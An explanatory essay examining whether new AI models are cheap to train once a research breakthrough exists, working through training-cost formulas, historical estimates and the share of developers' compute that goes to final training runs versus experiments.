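# Whether new AI models are cheap to train once the research breakthrough exists

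## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, and for a large model it takes thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) running for weeks or months. A breakthrough here means a new method that lets models do more, or do the same with much less computing. Examples include the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models now use, and reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering.

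People often say that the breakthrough is the expensive part, and that training further models afterward is cheap and not very complicated. If they are right, a leading company cannot profit from a discovery for long, and a rival with good engineers and few chips can stay close behind. Otherwise, whoever owns the most chips stays ahead even when everyone knows the method.

The claim is about both cost and difficulty, which can vary separately. A training run can be expensive but simple if the developer repeats a familiar procedure on more chips, or cheap but complicated if a small team has to work out details that the inventors never published. A team can also know exactly what it wants to build and still need a long time to build it. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives an example in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). While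 OpenAI was training o1, its first reasoning model, the researchers already knew that they wanted the model to use tools as it reasoned. McGrew calls the idea "pretty obvious", but it was hard to implement and took about six months to reach the public, in the later model o3.

### How a model is made

Work on a new model starts with ideas for improving on the last one, perhaps a change to the network's design or a better mix of data. Researchers can rarely tell which ideas will work without testing them, so they run experiments, mostly on models much smaller than the one they mean to release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, lists other uses of a developer's chips at this stage, such as generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and training models that the company never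 releases. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write tests to measure it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the ideas that succeed into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others.

Then comes the final training run, the one that produces the model a developer releases. Its first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. By McGrew's account, pretraining a leading model occupies a company's whole data center for months. He also says that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the computing that goes into it. In other words, equal steps in ability need equal multiplications of computing. If one step took ten times the computing, two steps would take a hundred times and three a thousand.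 (The factor of ten is only for illustration.)

In post-training, which comes next, the developer shows the pretrained model examples of good answers, adjusts it to people's preferences, and, for reasoning models, applies reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), explained reinforcement learning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model attempts a problem, sometimes over many thousands of steps, a grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step. This takes a lot of computing for a small amount of learning. Sutskever thought companies might already be spending more on it than on pretraining, though he was going by what people said on Twitter.

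Safety tests come before release, and after release the developer pays for more computing to serve customers. That later expense does not bear on the claim, but the cost of experiments does. "The cost of training a model" usually means the cost of the final run alone, as Denain and Wu point out, and at the three companies they examined, final runs used only a minority of the computing that went into development. So a figure for the final run covers only the cost of carrying out the recipe, and a company that does not yet have a working recipe has to pay for more, including experiments.

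### Rebuilding, catching up and scaling up

"Training further models" covers at least three different tasks.

Rebuilding means training a new model of the same kind and quality as one that already exists. For example, a student today might train a language model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The claim is most likely to be true in cases like this, because the method is public, chips are far better than they were in 2019, and the student already knows it can be done.

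Catching up means matching the frontier, the most capable models of the day, using methods that others found first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, several other developers released reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less computing. These followers could skip part of the search, but they still had to find out which details mattered and carry out their own training runs. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need, say, three months to train its own model, and the leaders would keep working during that time. *Keeping up with the GPTs* expresses doubt that copying can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

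Scaling up means using a known method to train a model larger than any before it. One example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model yet and a further scaling of pretraining, with some new supervision techniques alongside traditional ones. OpenAI did not need a discovery on the order of the Transformer to build it, but it could not simply run the old procedure for longer. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the team could not have trained the model on exactly the software stack it had used for GPT-4.

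The same model can pass through all three categories over time. Training a model of GPT-4's quality was scaling up when OpenAI did it, catching up for the rivals who matched it over the following year or so, and is rebuilding for anyone who does it now. This causes a lot of confusion, because people quote a low price for rebuilding as though it applied to the other two. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is hard to classify. Its developer put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, and the programmer Simon Willison concluded that a "frontier-class" model could now be trained for under $6 million, though he noted that this meant the 2024 version of the frontier. The blogger Zvi, in *DeepSeek v3*, judged it plausibly level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, and OpenAI had already moved on to o1. Whether DeepSeek had caught up or had rebuilt something slightly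 old depends on which OpenAI model is used for comparison.

### Cheap compared with what?

"Cheap relative to the breakthrough" could mean cheap compared with the computing used for one successful discovery, with the whole search, including failures, or with everything a developer spends on research in a year. These amounts differ so much that the choice of comparison can determine whether the claim is true.

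Suppose a company discovers a new training method (all numbers here are invented). The experiment that first showed it working used $1 million of computing. The whole search cost $200 million, including every failed idea and the larger tests the company needed before it trusted the method. The company spends $2 billion a year on development compute, which is all the computing it uses to develop models. Now consider three final training runs that use the new method.

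| Task | Cost of the final run | Compared with the successful experiment | Compared with the whole search | Compared with a year's development compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | $5 million | 5 times | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Catching up | $100 million | 100 times | 50% | 5% |
| Scaling up | $1 billion | 1,000 times | 5 times | 50% |

The $100 million training run cost far more than the discovery itself, which cost almost nothing, but it was a negligible part of the research budget. Whether the run counts as cheap depends on the comparison.

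Of the three yardsticks, the successful experiment makes breakthroughs look cheapest. Sutskever told Patel that no single experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. But a lab can identify the successful experiment only afterwards. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design because people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed with that history. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas and less computing power than its rivals would know which one was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others, and that proving a different idea does not take the largest possible scale. He may be right, but SSI had raised $3 billion, which suggests that finding a breakthrough costs more than the experiment that ends up in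 the paper.

The cost of the whole search fits the wording of the claim best, since a follower hopes to avoid paying it. It is also the hardest cost to measure, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, and a failed experiment may have taught researchers something they used years later on another project.

A year's development compute turns up most often in arguments because it is easier to estimate from outside. It is a flawed measure of what breakthroughs cost, because it includes the final runs and much of the rest goes to things other than discovery, such as making data or running checks before the next large training run. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次* reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that these checks now use as much computing as training an entire model took 18 months earlier. (The headline makes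 a bigger comparison, between a single run now and all of OpenAI's computing 18 months ago, so the exact claim is uncertain.) Such checks count as research in a budget, but a company scaling up a known method would have to pay for them anyway.

None of these ratios tells anyone whether they can afford a run. Five percent of $2 billion is still $100 million.

### Who has said what

The best-known statement against the claim came from Altman in June 2023. Analytics Drift reported that at an Economic Times event in Delhi, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google in India, asked him about Indian startups building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Anandan wanted to know whether three very clever engineers with $10 million, rather than $100 million, could build "something truly substantial". Altman replied that "it's totally hopeless to compete with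 us on training foundation models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025). He added that the startups should try anyway. Anandan had asked about building something substantial, but Altman answered only about competing with OpenAI, which means catching up or scaling up. He did not deny that a small team could rebuild last year's model.

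In late December 2024, just after DeepSeek released V3, Altman wrote on X that it is relatively easy to copy something that you know works, and extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work. This is compatible with the Delhi remark, though it sounds like the opposite, if copying means reproducing an existing result and competing means keeping up with a company that keeps improving. Both statements also suited OpenAI, since the earlier one discouraged competitors and the later one played down what a competitor had done.

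A month later, when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made headlines, people on X dug up the Delhi clip to mock it. In India in February 2025, Altman said the remark had perhaps been "taken out of context", according to Storyboard18. He still thought that staying at the frontier of pretrained models was expensive, but that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, had changed the situation, along with what the field had learned about small models. He said of small reasoning models that "it's not cheap, it's still expensive to train them, but it's doable".

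Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has put the case for the claim more strongly. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in January 2026 that he told CNBC Chinese developers were months rather than years behind. He said they could catch up, but Dataconomy quotes him as saying that to invent something is "about 100 times harder than it is to copy it". He gave no measurement to support that figure, and "harder" need not mean more expensive.

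McGrew comes close to the opposite view. He expects that people looking back from 2035 will find no fundamental concept beyond Transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, all of which already exist. He calls this view potentially controversial and half hopes it is wrong. He says that scaling and refining those ideas is still "extremely hard" and "takes a lot of brain power", and that people outside the leading companies probably no longer see the refinements. While at OpenAI, he would read academic papers and recognise things the company had found long before. If he is right, "the method is known" can mean that everybody knows the outline but only a few companies know how to make it work well, and a newcomer would have to rediscover their refinements.

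Sutskever disagrees with McGrew about where the difficulty lies. He told Patel that scaling up pretraining appealed to companies because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". They knew that more data and computing would get them something back. Research is less certain, and he thinks the field now has more companies than ideas. Scaling can be low-risk and still expensive, however, and Sutskever said that having much more computing helps in building the very best system. When everyone is working within the same paradigm, he said, computing becomes one of the big things that set companies apart.

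## What does it cost to train one leading model, and how has that changed?

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders usually work it out from the amount of arithmetic involved. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Anyone who knows a run's total FLOP can turn it into money:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

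The peak is the chip's top speed according to its manufacturer, and utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves. Utilization falls well short of 100%, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Multiplying the peak by the utilization, and then by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the FLOP one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chip-hours to pay for.

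Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilization, each chip performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The run would take about 94 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $190 million. With 50,000 chips, it would last about eleven weeks.

The result moves a lot when the assumptions change:

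| Assumptions for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 30% utilization, $2 an hour | 94 million | $187 million |
| Same, but 20% utilization | 140 million | $281 million |
| Same, but 40% utilization | 70 million | $140 million |
| Same, but 8-bit numbers | 47 million | $94 million |
| Same, but $4 an hour | 94 million | $374 million |
| 16-bit numbers, 20% utilization, $4 an hour | 140 million | $562 million |
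| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization, $1 an hour | 35 million | $35 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 16, though both describe a run of the same size. The number format is easy to overlook, but an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, at some loss of precision. An operation counts as one FLOP in either format. The speed difference is larger on newer chips. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, points out in a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026) that Nvidia's Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

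The hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company covers the chip, its server, the network, the electricity and the company's profit. A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay that profit, so its hourly costs are usually lower.

### What runs cost up to 2023

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), gives the most detailed history of these costs. It covers models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The summary on Epoch AI's website, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), gives the number of models studied as 45, while a revised version of the paper gives 41. The researchers estimated the costs in three ways.

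Cottier and colleagues prefer to measure a run's amortized cost, which is the value its hardware loses during the run plus the electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and they assumed that hardware is worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. The loss per chip-hour is roughly the hardware's value at the start of the run × 0.32 ÷ 8,760, the number of hours in a year. If a chip and its share of the server and network are worth $30,000 (a round number for illustration), the loss is about $1.10 an hour before electricity.

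The second method uses the formula above with historical cloud prices. It gave costs about twice as high on average, and Cottier and colleagues think it overstates what leading developers pay, since most own their chips or have private rental deals. The two methods' growth estimates were much closer. The cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 under the first method (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 under the second. Excluding models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, raises the first figure to about 3. The cost of TPUs is partly guesswork because Google has never sold them.

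By the preferred method, GPT-4 was the most expensive announced model to train, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend and expected a training run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

The third method tries to include the work that came before the final run, which those figures leave out. It takes much more effort, so Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. To allow for experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation, they multiplied the computing in the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4. Then they added the pay of the researchers and engineers.

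Staff made up 29% to 49% of total development cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. GPT-4's hardware cost was under $40 million for the final training run but $90 million for all of development, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. The number of people credited also rose, from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, so staff's share of the cost hardly changed. If the research were over once the method existed, one might expect that share to fall as training runs grew, though two models are too few to show a trend.

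The staff figures are also the least certain in the study. Cottier and colleagues took the lists of contributors from the developers' papers and guessed how much of each person's time went into the model. For three of the four models, their middle guess was 20% of a full-time job. Staff made up 49% of Gemini Ultra's cost, the highest of the four, but they suspect that this is too high, because Google's paper lists 941 people and Google gets its own chips cheaply. Much of the staff's pay is in company shares. Without those, staff accounted for at most a third of the cost of any of the four models.

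The allowance for experiments may be too low for more recent models. It is based on evidence about Meta's data centers and three older models, GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was about ten times the cost of its final training runs. The study also omits the cost of acquiring training data.

### Where costs stand in 2026

According to Epoch AI's database, training the most advanced models now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same database to chart the record cost of a training run through July 2026. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after adjusting for inflation. That would take it from $40 million to about $400 million.

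The tenfold rise is smaller than the 2024 study would have predicted. At 2.4 times a year, the record cost would have risen about eighteenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026. A tenfold rise over those 40 months is about a doubling each year. The rise was also uneven. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record may have risen since then without appearing in the data, because Epoch AI can't estimate the cost of a run if the developer reveals too little about it.

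Grok 4 is also a useful check on the formula. At $2 an hour and 30% utilization, its 5 × 10^26 FLOP should cost about $940 million, whereas Epoch AI estimates around $500 million. The gap is consistent with the 2024 study, in which costs based on rental prices were roughly double the cost of owning the hardware.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate, with training costs growing 3.5 times a year. It also reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, which accounts for most of the growth in cost. The three growth rates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things: the 2.4 covers large models of all kinds since 2016, the 5 covers only language models, and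 Poleg's chart follows a single record.

The same numbers imply that a training run of fixed size would cost about a third less every year if only chip prices changed. Training a leading model has still become more expensive, because developers have spent far more than that saving on making the runs larger.

### Why GPT-5 took less computing than GPT-4.5

Since about 2024, though, the largest runs have often not produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

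Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a better use for its computing. Until then, most developers had spent about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training. With the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the huge pretraining budget. Suppose a model needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind of post-training. With the new kind, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could give the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

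These numbers are illustrative. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI estimated it from limited data. In a footnote, it estimates that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, well above the $200 million in the example.

Later figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, support the same conclusion. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 did better on this than OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, so post-training had more than made up for o3's worse pretraining loss.

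Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and computing power to give GPT-4.5 the new post-training too, though doing so would presumably have produced a better model than GPT-5. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a problem takes longer and costs more with a larger model. The developer also has to test which settings work and collect good problems for the model to practice on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI took a smaller model and gave it as much post-training as it could.

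OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI didn't yet know how to make good use of a larger one. The new methods existed, and OpenAI had invented some of them, but it needed more experiments to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing in total than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Developers also can't repeat this saving for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase the computing used in this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pretraining computing to 100% in eight months. At that point, tripling post-training would double the computing for the whole run. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more computing than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and published the pretraining loss of its successor,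 GPT-6.2 Astra, but readers can't tell from a loss figure how much computing was used.

### Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan's post also included a rare disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, similarly said on X that people tend to overestimate the computing Anthropic's models need.

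Under the assumptions in the example above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million, so most of these models cost less than that to train. This fits an earlier note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, reposted by Willison (2025), in which he wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Under the same assumptions, $30 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger.

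Some of Anthropic's largest models may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The disclosure covers only "most" of the models released in 2026, and a company releases more small and medium-sized models than very large ones. Nesov thinks this leaves room for Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to be exceptions. An estimate on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 200,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of Amazon's chips, working with 8-bit numbers for three months at 40% utilization. At $2 an hour each, that many H100s would cost nearly $900 million over the three months. But this is what Anthropic could have done with the chips it probably had, and the disclosure gives some reason to lower such estimates. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the disclosure he halved his estimate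 of the chips involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

The figure includes post-training, which McCandlish confirmed on X, according to backslashN, the LessWrong user whose post Nesov was answering. It doesn't include experiments or three internal models that Anthropic hadn't released, two of which scored higher on Anthropic's capabilities index than any Claude model it had released. If a developer keeps training an existing model and releases the result under a new version number, as Nesov suspects Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, it's unclear whether the count covers all of the model's training or only the latest part. It's also unclear whether a smaller model's total should include the training of a larger model that generates data for it. Epoch AI had raised that problem a year earlier, and it matters here because a cheap training run may depend on an earlier, expensive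 one.

Kaplan attributes the low numbers to very rapid improvements in methods. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the speed of its research. He still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

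If he is right, the price of a frontier run could stop rising and start falling with the price of chips. That would support the claim that training is cheap once the research is done, but only for a company with methods as good as Anthropic's. Some people suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that its rivals had when it trained Grok 4. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

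California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use the 10^26 threshold to decide which models count as frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025, and projected from the trend that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 did not cross it.

### The run and the data center

All these figures are calculated as if a developer could buy exactly the number of chip-hours it needs. By that calculation, 94 million chip-hours cost the same on 1,000 chips as on 50,000. But with 1,000 chips the run would take almost eleven years, and the model would be obsolete by the time it was finished. The developer needs tens of thousands of chips at once, connected closely enough to work on one model.

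Buying the chips to train a model costs far more than using them for a single run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times their $40 million estimate for the final training run. Across the models they studied, hardware cost 10 to 100 times as much to buy as to use for the run. After the run, the same chips can train the next model or serve customers.

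The sums are larger now. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The training run in the estimate for Mythos would occupy about 300 megawatts for three months, and that much capacity costs about $11 billion to build. If the owner spreads the construction cost evenly over five years (a simplification, since buildings outlast chips), three months of use comes to about $640 million, including operating costs. Again, the developer needs access to data center capacity worth nearly twenty times the price of the run.

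A newcomer could rent the chips instead of buying them, but somebody would still have to build the data center, and a cloud company is unlikely to keep 200,000 chips free for a customer who wants them for three months and may not come back. The newcomer would probably have to sign a much longer contract, then find another use for the chips after the training run.

A company that already has the chips has paid for most of the run in advance. Using them for training means giving up other work they could have done, such as running experiments or answering customers. For such a company, $190 million is not a large sum. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

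## How much of a developer's computing goes into the final training run?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each put less than a quarter of their spending on development compute into final training runs. The estimates count the final runs for all the models each company released over about a year.

| Company | Spending period | Development compute | Final training runs | Share |
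|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The cost of each final run is the company's total multiplied by the final run's share. The estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

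### Where the shares come from

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had amortized the research figure, meaning it spread the expense over "multiple years" and charged only part of it to 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI used three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall to 8%. The figures also include projections for the last three months of 2024. Epoch AI thinks they are about right, partly because they fit OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion and its reportedly large losses.

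A company pays for a model's training some months before releasing it. Epoch AI therefore compared 2024 spending with the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, an early version of o3 and the video model Sora Turbo.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI had better evidence about the data center than about the FLOP count, so it estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $370 million. With the highest value in every range, it would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of $5 billion. The estimates for some other models are much less precise. Sora Turbo's ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

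The Chinese figures rest on firmer evidence about total spending. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on development compute in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. Neither company's documents covered all of 2025, so Denain and Wu took the latest twelve months available and matched them to releases one quarter later. These were the models MiniMax released in 2025 and those Z.ai released from October 2024 to September 2025. The one-quarter delay is a rule of thumb, and a large model that took longer to come out could be counted in the wrong year.

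Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by applying the formula explained earlier to the FLOP figures in Epoch AI's database. They assumed that the companies trained on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly, so they used a fairly low utilization for pretraining, mostly between 15% and 35%. They took prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random. Each repetition used the same price and utilization for every model, since a company that gets cheap chips probably gets them for all its runs. This keeps the uncertainty wide, because an overestimate for one model can't cancel an underestimate for another.

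Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty. Its utilization is much lower than pretraining's because the model spends most of the time generating attempts at problems. Denain and Wu put this utilization at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Going by the geometric mean of each range, the appendix's figures would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

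### One video model at MiniMax

MiniMax's share is the highest of the three, and much of the difference may come from a single model. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02, which generates video, cost about $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They estimate that this was about 40% of the company's total for final runs. ($18 million is more than half of the $32 million total, but the middle values of such uncertain estimates don't add up exactly.) They argue that the high cost is plausible because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue.

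Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. The 90% range for the 12.2% estimate is 6.4% to 23.5%, so the share for MiniMax's language models might have been smaller than OpenAI's or more than twice as large.

The 12.2% figure also understates the final-run share for the rest of MiniMax's work. Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training from the final runs, but they couldn't remove its experiments from total development compute. If Hailuo used a third of that total, in line with its share of revenue, final runs would make up about 18% of the rest.

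The estimate of Z.ai's share may be too high. Its disclosed total covers what it paid outside companies for computing, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. Any development work on that equipment would raise the total and lower the share.

### Dollars and arithmetic

These are all shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run. Engineers prepare a final run carefully so that the chips stay busy. During experiments, jobs crash and chips sit idle while a researcher looks for a bug or decides what to try next, and the company still pays for that time.

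If utilization is 30% in final runs and 15% in everything else, final runs account for about 17.5% of OpenAI's FLOP (compared with 9.6% of the money), 22% of Z.ai's (12.3%), and 37% of MiniMax's (22.6%). That is still a minority at all three. Final runs would reach half of OpenAI's FLOP only if they used the chips more than nine times as efficiently as its other work, which seems unlikely. The gap in utilization may also be narrowing, because reinforcement learning has low utilization and is taking up more of the final run.

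Money is the better measure of what it costs to develop a model, because experiments with low utilization still occupy chips that the company has to own or rent.

### Anthropic's bill

OpenAI's 2024 computing budget is small by current standards. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of spending on final runs for that year, but the best recent figures for a leading developer's total computing spending come from Anthropic's plan to go public.

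On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public sale of shares. The filing lists $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports an estimate from the filing that less than a third went to serving customers. That leaves at least about $6 billion for everything else in six months, more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on development compute in all of 2024.

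Spending has risen further since then. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares the company's $433 million bill in 2023 with a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in July to September 2026, based on the research firm Sacra's figure of $9.863 billion for those three months. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year.

Some of the latest rise reflects higher prices. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion for short-term computing, which costs much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

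None of these figures separates final runs from experiments, but a rough calculation shows that one run can be a small share of the total. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $187 million with chips at $2 an hour, as estimated earlier. That is about 2% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, or 3% of the $6 billion that did not go to serving customers. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many of Anthropic's runs cost even less.

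This calculation covers only one run, but Anthropic released several models in 2026. Five runs of that size would cost about 10% of the half-year bill. A single run as large as the outside estimate for Mythos would cost nearly $900 million, which is also about 10%. At $1 per chip-hour, which a company with large long-term contracts might approach, a single 10^26 FLOP run would cost half as much, or 1% of the bill. To spend half of the $6 billion on final runs, Anthropic would have needed 16 runs of 10^26 FLOP in six months at $2 per chip-hour, and eight even at $4.

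The comparison is also uncertain because Anthropic may have trained a model it released in 2026 partly in 2025, when it was spending far less on computing. "Compute and infrastructure" is an accounting category, so part of the $6 billion may have paid for things other than training and research, such as running the models that Anthropic's own staff use at work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three things the company thinks the public should be able to follow. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

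This split separates safety from other work, so it doesn't show the share that goes into final runs. A single week would be a poor guide to that share anyway, because a final run can occupy much of a company's computing for months and then stop. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that, by Anthropic's account, safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so its 6% doesn't measure the effort that goes into it. Computing use can be a poor measure of effort in other research too, since a team might spend a year thinking about an idea and test it on a few dozen chips.

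### What the rest of the money pays for

OpenAI's 9.6% would support the claim directly if the rest of the budget went to finding the recipe. A company that learned the recipe from someone else should then save about 90%. Denain and Wu argue more cautiously that if most of the spending is exploration, a competitor who learns what works could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost.

The other nine tenths includes exploration, but also rehearsals for the final runs (which the industry calls derisking runs), failed runs, synthetic data and models that the company did not release.

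For a company that already knows the method, some of these expenses are easier to avoid than others. If it also learns which ideas failed, it can skip many of the small tests that ruled them out. It still needs training data, and if the original developer used models to generate much of its data, the company has to generate its own or get it from another company's model. Rehearsals are harder to avoid because they test the company's own chips, software and data. Engineers may know from a rival's paper that a training method works without knowing whether a run that uses it will crash on 50,000 chips in their own data center.

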